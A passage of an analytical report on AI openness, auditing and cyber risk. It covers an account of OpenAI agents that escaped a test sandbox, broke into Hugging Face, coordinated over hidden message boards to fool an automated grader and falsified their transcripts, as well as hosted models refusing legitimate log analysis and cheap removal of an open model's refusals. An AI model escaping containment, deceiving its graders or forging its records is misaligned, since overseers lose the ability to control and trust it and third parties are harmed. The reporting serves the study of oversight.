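For the largest OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, the published training data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* describes how the tracing system searches all of it for the wording of an answer, in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or include part of a word.
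2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, that means 23 stretches.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
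4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the whole answer, and highlights the matches.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the system uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match starting at a given word, it looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in the index. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

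In one example, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user can open a training document with the same words and follow a link to the web page it came from. The match doesn't prove the statement is true or that the model learned it from that page, since the page may be wrong and the model could have learned the fact from thousands of other documents.

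A failed search also proves little, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method, because each new name interrupted the match and the true source no longer ranked first.

If DeepSeek published its data, the same kind of search could help explain R1's censorship. R1 has answered a question about Taiwan by calling it "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Finding that phrase in a news article would suggest that R1 might have picked it up from the web, while finding it in example answers written for fine-tuning would be strong evidence that DeepSeek had taught R1 to say it. Refusals would be harder to trace, because "I cannot answer that question" could match many documents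 unrelated to politics. Auditors would do better to investigate refusals by reading the fine-tuning data directly, as Rager and colleagues could with Tulu-3.

### The argument for publishing training data

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that weights without data are "open distribution" rather than an open model. Landay agrees with the July open letter's opposition to restrictions but thinks it doesn't go far enough. People who download weights can run a model, but they can't see how its developer built it or study how its data shaped its cultural assumptions. Stanford HAI wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a thorough account of the data that others can audit.

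The research on censorship supports Landay on causes. Researchers with R1's weights measured its censorship, drew out some of what it concealed and partly removed the censorship, but they couldn't establish where it came from. Landay goes too far in suggesting that without the training data outsiders can only observe a finished system and guess. Waight and colleagues didn't need Llama's original training data for their experiment, and Casademunt and colleagues could tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge without Qwen's.

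Developers also have reasons to keep data private. Rager and colleagues note that training data is a competitive advantage and that disclosing it can have legal consequences. Allen Institute researchers warn that a search tool makes copyrighted text and personal information in the data easier to find. Showing the data to chosen auditors in confidence would avoid many of these problems, and might provide the auditable account that Landay gives as an alternative. It would help less with government-mandated censorship, because the same government could choose the auditors.

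Even complete training data wouldn't always reveal what caused a behaviour. To show that certain documents produced it, researchers have to train the model with and without them and compare the results. Few people outside the largest companies could afford to do that for a model the size of R1, so most such evidence will come from smaller models.

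## The Hugging Face breach and the inspection of closed models by invitation

Researchers could study R1's censorship without DeepSeek's help because they had the weights. When a closed model misbehaves, outsiders see only what its developer chooses to show them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study what its models had done.

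### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. As OpenAI (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting such attacks. The agents' only network access was to Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

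Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but couldn't tell which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI didn't yet know that its models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the attack on Artifactory on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

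The July open letter said that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Hugging Face, an outsider, detected this failure before OpenAI understood it, because Hugging Face was the victim. But it had only a log of more than 17,000 actions on its own systems, and it couldn't learn whose agents they were or what the agents were trying to do until OpenAI came forward.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

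Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company.

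Willison (2026), writing the day after OpenAI's announcement, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The incident is good evidence that open-weight models help defenders, but it provides little evidence about audits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read a log, and access to GLM's weights revealed nothing about OpenAI's models. The defence also did not depend on compulsory openness, since Z.ai had published the model by choice.

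OpenAI lifted its refusals for people it trusted. The outside researchers who later investigated the breach met the same kind of block on its GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters for them. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have sent its log and credentials to the company whose models had attacked it.

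### The terms of the outside investigation

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI:

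- Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although METR had proposed in July that investigations should cover both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

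OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its staff have said publicly that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the excluded subjects. OpenAI was frank about some of them in its technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admitted missing several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. But the investigators didn't see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

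About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal prototype. The investigators couldn't query it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

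OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed details of how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

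### What the investigators could establish

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

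OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get the test solutions, but the investigators found a different main motive. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, says that the agents had a method for producing any flag within four hours. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check.

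Hugging Face couldn't have worked this out from its log, which recorded the agents' actions but not their reasons. The reasons matter for safety because an agent that steals answers has found a shortcut, whereas these agents ran a shared research programme to deceive the system that graded them. The report therefore shows that outsiders with access to good records can correct a developer's account without seeing the model's weights or activations.

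Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such false entries. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler false entries.

The investigators found a way to check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their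 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is much better than taking a developer's word, but it depends on the board's contents, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines running Artifactory. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages.

A more serious weakness is that the investigators couldn't read most of the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol was also the other model in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also described one agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it.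 The investigators caught no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed one. An open-weight model running at OpenAI's offices might have provided a second reading without any transcript leaving the building.

Publishing weights would have done little for the rest of this investigation. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a duty to publish released models would not have covered it. The weights also contain no record of what 1,200 agents wrote to each other over several days. The investigators could have used a working copy to test how the prototype behaved under different conditions, but supervised use on OpenAI's servers would have been enough for that. Publishing the weights would have given everyone a model that had just helped break into another company.

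### Graded access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can query several versions of a model, including one not trained to refuse requests, read the model's written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The middle level adds output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data and the filters' responses. The highest adds full access to activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, a detailed account of the training data and complete reports of the developer's own tests.

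Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level of access for minor updates, the middle one for large gains in ability, and the highest when a release decision depends on the result. In January 2026 they considered the middle level "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they justify, including how well they would withstand deception by the audited company. Its cost estimates are loose.

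| Assurance | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks or a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months; grey-box access, interviews, records of decisions and incidents | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
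| High | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited assurance as a minimum for advanced AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January. Many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they describe.

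The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of these levels. Access to raw reasoning and an unfiltered model still counts as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. Incident records and staff interviews belong to moderate assurance, but six days is much less time than even a limited audit takes. The computing credit alone cost about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for a limited audit, which suggests that its estimates may be too low for incidents involving many agents.

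The breach does support one of the paper's main arguments, that auditors should examine a whole company instead of one product. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor establishes that the best-known model is well controlled but misses a riskier one that only employees use. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's public products before July would have missed the prototype.

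### Letting auditors in while the weights stay put

Developers have several ways to give auditors inside access without handing over a copy of the model. They can offer structured access, through an interface like NDIF's that runs auditors' computations on the developer's own servers. They can also have auditors work at their offices on monitored computers. A third option is the "clean room" that companies use when negotiating a merger, an isolated room or computer system in which outsiders analyse confidential material. The companies staff these rooms with "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where what they learn would create a conflict of interest.

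The table sets developers' main objections beside safeguards that Charnock and colleagues and *Frontier AI Auditing* propose.

| Objection | How the harm could arise | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model | An auditor uses probabilities, activations or gradients to work out the model's design, or even its weights | Structured access; work on site |
| Leaks that help attackers | An auditor's fine-tuning data or notes on bypassing a filter reach the wrong people | Encrypted transfer; secrecy agreements; redaction of hazardous details |
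| Loss of trade secrets | An auditor who works for several developers carries knowledge from one to another | Clean teams; dividing the work so that nobody sees everything |
| Misuse | An auditor uses a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack | Staff screening; logs of every operation; accounts that expire |
| Demands on staff | Employees have to supervise auditors and answer their questions | Standard terms; one employee who coordinates the audit |

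Reconstruction is the hardest of these to prevent. An interface stops an auditor from copying the weights file, but the auditor still receives numbers computed from the weights, and reconstruction methods work from such numbers. A developer would therefore also need to limit how many of these numbers leave its servers. Compressing activations, as Goyal, Cen and Ho did, would help. On-site work offers more protection, because an auditor can study the numbers there and leave with only the conclusions.

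Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage all these risks with safeguards that other industries already use. That seems right for documents and staff knowledge, because banks and drug companies routinely show secrets to inspectors. The comparison is weaker for activations and gradients, because an inspector might be able to use them to reconstruct the model, a risk with no equivalent in a bank audit. Only trials on closed models can show how well the safeguards work for these. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken smaller steps by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

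Some safeguards also make it easier for the developer to watch the auditor. A developer that owns the computers and logs every operation can learn the auditor's test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends secure environments that protect both sides' secrets, like the enclave used to test Gemini. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure enclaves, though only on small systems that no customer used.

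### The independence of an invited auditor

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credit, but it says it still wasn't fully independent. In a footnote, the investigators write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the report's emphasis and tone in places, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

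Readers have some reason to trust those conclusions. The report contradicts OpenAI's first account of the motive, details its own weaknesses and shows that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they needed more data. The goodwill that softened the wording probably also helped the investigators get most of the transcripts. Readers can't judge how a less cooperative developer would have behaved, or what the investigators would have found if they had chosen the questions.

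Greenblatt calls the arrangement an "excellent precedent". One reader on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also appeared, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, required by law if necessary. Crash investigators don't need an airline's goodwill to see the wreckage, so they can publish findings the airline dislikes and still investigate its next crash.

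Much of *Frontier AI Auditing* is about financial independence. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that no single client provide too much of an auditor's income, and that payment not depend on the findings. METR's experience suggests that access matters at least as much as money, since an auditor who charges nothing can still not be invited back.

Other proposals in the paper address that problem more directly. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, and auditors could widen their inquiry if they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors, but the auditors would keep their objections on record. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Under these rules, METR's investigators could have pursued the message boards of May and the events after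 13 July, or reported publicly that OpenAI had refused. A company could still decline an audit altogether unless a law required one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Invited auditors also depend on employees who will speak frankly to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

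The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

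Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but received no further details. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

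The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing such a policy, especially while it asks outsiders to trust its security. But it has given outsiders no way to tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too open with an investigator. The dismissals came more than a month after METR's report, so they can't have affected what employees told the investigators in August.

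OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may affect what employees tell future evaluators. The three said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. An employee who has followed the case has good reason to consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions, or to say less. That would weaken an audit even if the evaluator had every activation and transcript, because METR's investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets had been assembled and what might be missing from them.

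An access agreement could reduce this risk by stating which subjects employees may discuss with the auditor and who decides doubtful cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for agreements that define what auditors may examine, and for protected channels for employees to report that a company has withheld something. If OpenAI and METR had such written rules for staff and published them, outsiders could judge the dismissals against them.

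## GLM-5.3 and the security cost of releasing weights

GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that helped Hugging Face read its attack log, can also help people attack software. Its developer, Z.ai, published the weights on 16 June 2026. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the new model was so much better at breaking into software. Government institutes, security firms and a competitor have tested one or both models, and their tests provide unusually good evidence of what the releases made available to attackers.

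### What CAISI learned about GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, evaluated the model within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. The centre first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

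One of the main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns marks for each stage it reaches between crashing the program and taking control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the marks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, earned 57.2%.

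CAISI combined the results of several tests into a single scale that works like chess ratings. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

CAISI also tested Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software benchmark that CAISI keeps private, the model scored well below Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other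 Chinese models. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so these results show how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone.

All of these tests worked by giving the model inputs and scoring its outputs. CAISI used the weights to run a fixed copy of the model without Z.ai's permission, and didn't need to examine its internals. It tested the American models through their developers' interfaces, and for the ability tests it used versions with the external filters switched off. A government can therefore get similar evidence about a closed model if the developer cooperates, but Z.ai had little reason to cooperate with an American government agency.

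### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. Beginners with a technical background could typically solve 18 of them, and 8 require at least ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, found the closed model whose average score was nearest, and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

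The upper figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders, and a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or just be bad at following a long plan.

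The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed, so a four-month lag for an open model meant a much larger gap in ability in May than it would have in March. AISI did not predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

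### The August announcement

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists these results, all from Z.ai's own report:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

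The CyberGym score drew the most attention because it put an open-weight model ahead of the best closed ones. But GLM-5.3 led Fable 5 by only about ten of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran it through them once, so the lead could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 was probably about as good as the leading closed models at finding flaws, but it was clearly worse at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3 nevertheless improved most at exploitation, and Z.ai says the model's cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to build exploits improved more than Z.ai had intended.

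GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Tests of published weights can therefore miss what a model could do after more training. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it. About five weeks after CAISI finished, Z.ai showed that more training could double the model's score at building exploits. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training effort, but a government might, and it could have started with the weights published in June.

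Z.ai said it would spend the two weeks before release testing the model and strengthening its protections, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

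The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The site has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month. The full model has 753 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware, which most people don't have at home but anyone can rent.

Two weeks gave the security partners a short head start but probably little else, since software makers often need longer than that to write a fix and get customers to install it.

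### Anthropic's findings and the replies

On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells competing models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

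Anthropic supplied measurements on 29 September, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber abilities available to malicious actors. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises their figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second test, it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

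CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published twelve days earlier, sounds milder. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but placed it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, while the best American model scored 100%. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3, while CAISI compared it with the best models available. CAISI also counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

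Other testers found that GLM-5.3 had a real but limited ability to carry out cyberattacks. Irregular, an AI security firm, reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that people may be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. It cites a July evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. That was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 have made it outdated as evidence about open models in general.

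Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, accepts Anthropic's measurements but distrusts the conclusion that closed models are better. Vonk points out that Anthropic keeps its weights private and faces a cheaper rival in GLM-5.3, and that its report ends by urging governments to test Z.ai's next models. Vonk thinks Anthropic's concern can be genuine even though it is convenient for the company. The measurements are easier to trust than most, because any laboratory with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and try to repeat them.

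### What defenders gain

Fasano and colleagues grant that the same abilities can help people secure their systems. This is Z.ai's main argument for releasing the weights. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants small security teams to have tools that developers of closed models restrict to a few organisations.

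Prices support this argument. AISI estimated that one run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may well be able to afford only DeepSeek V4-Pro. A local copy also helps someone who can't send private code to another company, as it helped Hugging Face when closed models refused to read its log.

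However, much of what Z.ai describes doesn't require publishing weights. Z.ai can scan a public repository on its own servers, and it could let small teams use a hosted model after checking who they are.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on which tasks the model speeds up. Finding a flaw helps defenders immediately because their next step is to repair it. Building an exploit helps them decide which flaws are urgent, but attackers need it far more. GLM-5.3's results look good for defence on CyberGym but less good on ExploitBench, where it improved most. A repair also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use the same model to search for those who haven't.

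Researchers at Dream, a security firm, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported in August. One attack isn't enough to tell whether open tools help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Why release differs from hosting

Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai can apply the first two only on its own service, so people who download the weights get just the trained refusals.

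Anyone who holds GLM-5.3's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to do this and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and it did as well as before on science questions. Altered copies were online within days of the release.

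Fasano and colleagues also got the model, in its original or altered form, to comply with attack requests in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. They report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, outsiders can try only one of the three techniques through Anthropic's interface, because the other two require control over the model that customers don't have. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how the models are hosted, and is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

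Refusals would be a poor safeguard against hacking even if they worked perfectly, because a request to build an exploit looks much the same from a defender and an attacker. This is probably why GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped with every exploit task. A company that hosts a model can ask who the user is, give vetted defenders more freedom, and ban an account that turns out to belong to a criminal. It can also repair a safeguard after someone finds a way round it. AISI writes that developers lose these options permanently when they publish weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model.

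### Attempts to make release safer

OpenAI tried to measure the danger of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reasoned that attackers would retrain the model, so testing it as released would not be enough. They trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and tested those. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

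This is a much better test than asking whether a model refuses bad requests, and Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests before release would be stronger if it required such a test. But it measures only the worst that OpenAI's own team could do in 2025, and the weights stay available as training methods improve. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can later add to a model without changing its base.

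Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times the amount that safeguards added after training had. The filtering did not measurably reduce their ability in unrelated subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

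Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but it can't easily remove what a model needs to write exploits, because most of that is the skill at reading and writing code that customers pay for.

Filters also make mistakes, and modular training is meant to limit the harm those mistakes do. The developer trains the model to store a chosen kind of knowledge in a separate set of weights, which can be deleted before release. It could in principle keep the full model for vetted users and publish the reduced one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, who included Anthropic researchers, tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When some training text was mislabelled, their method removed biology with less damage to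 other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier method, which removes knowledge from a finished model. Their models had at most a few hundred million weights, though, so the result is weak evidence about a model the size of GLM-5.3.

AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could reduce the risk. That seems right for biology, but for hacking, none of these methods adds much protection beyond the choice of whether and when to publish the weights.

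### What one more release adds

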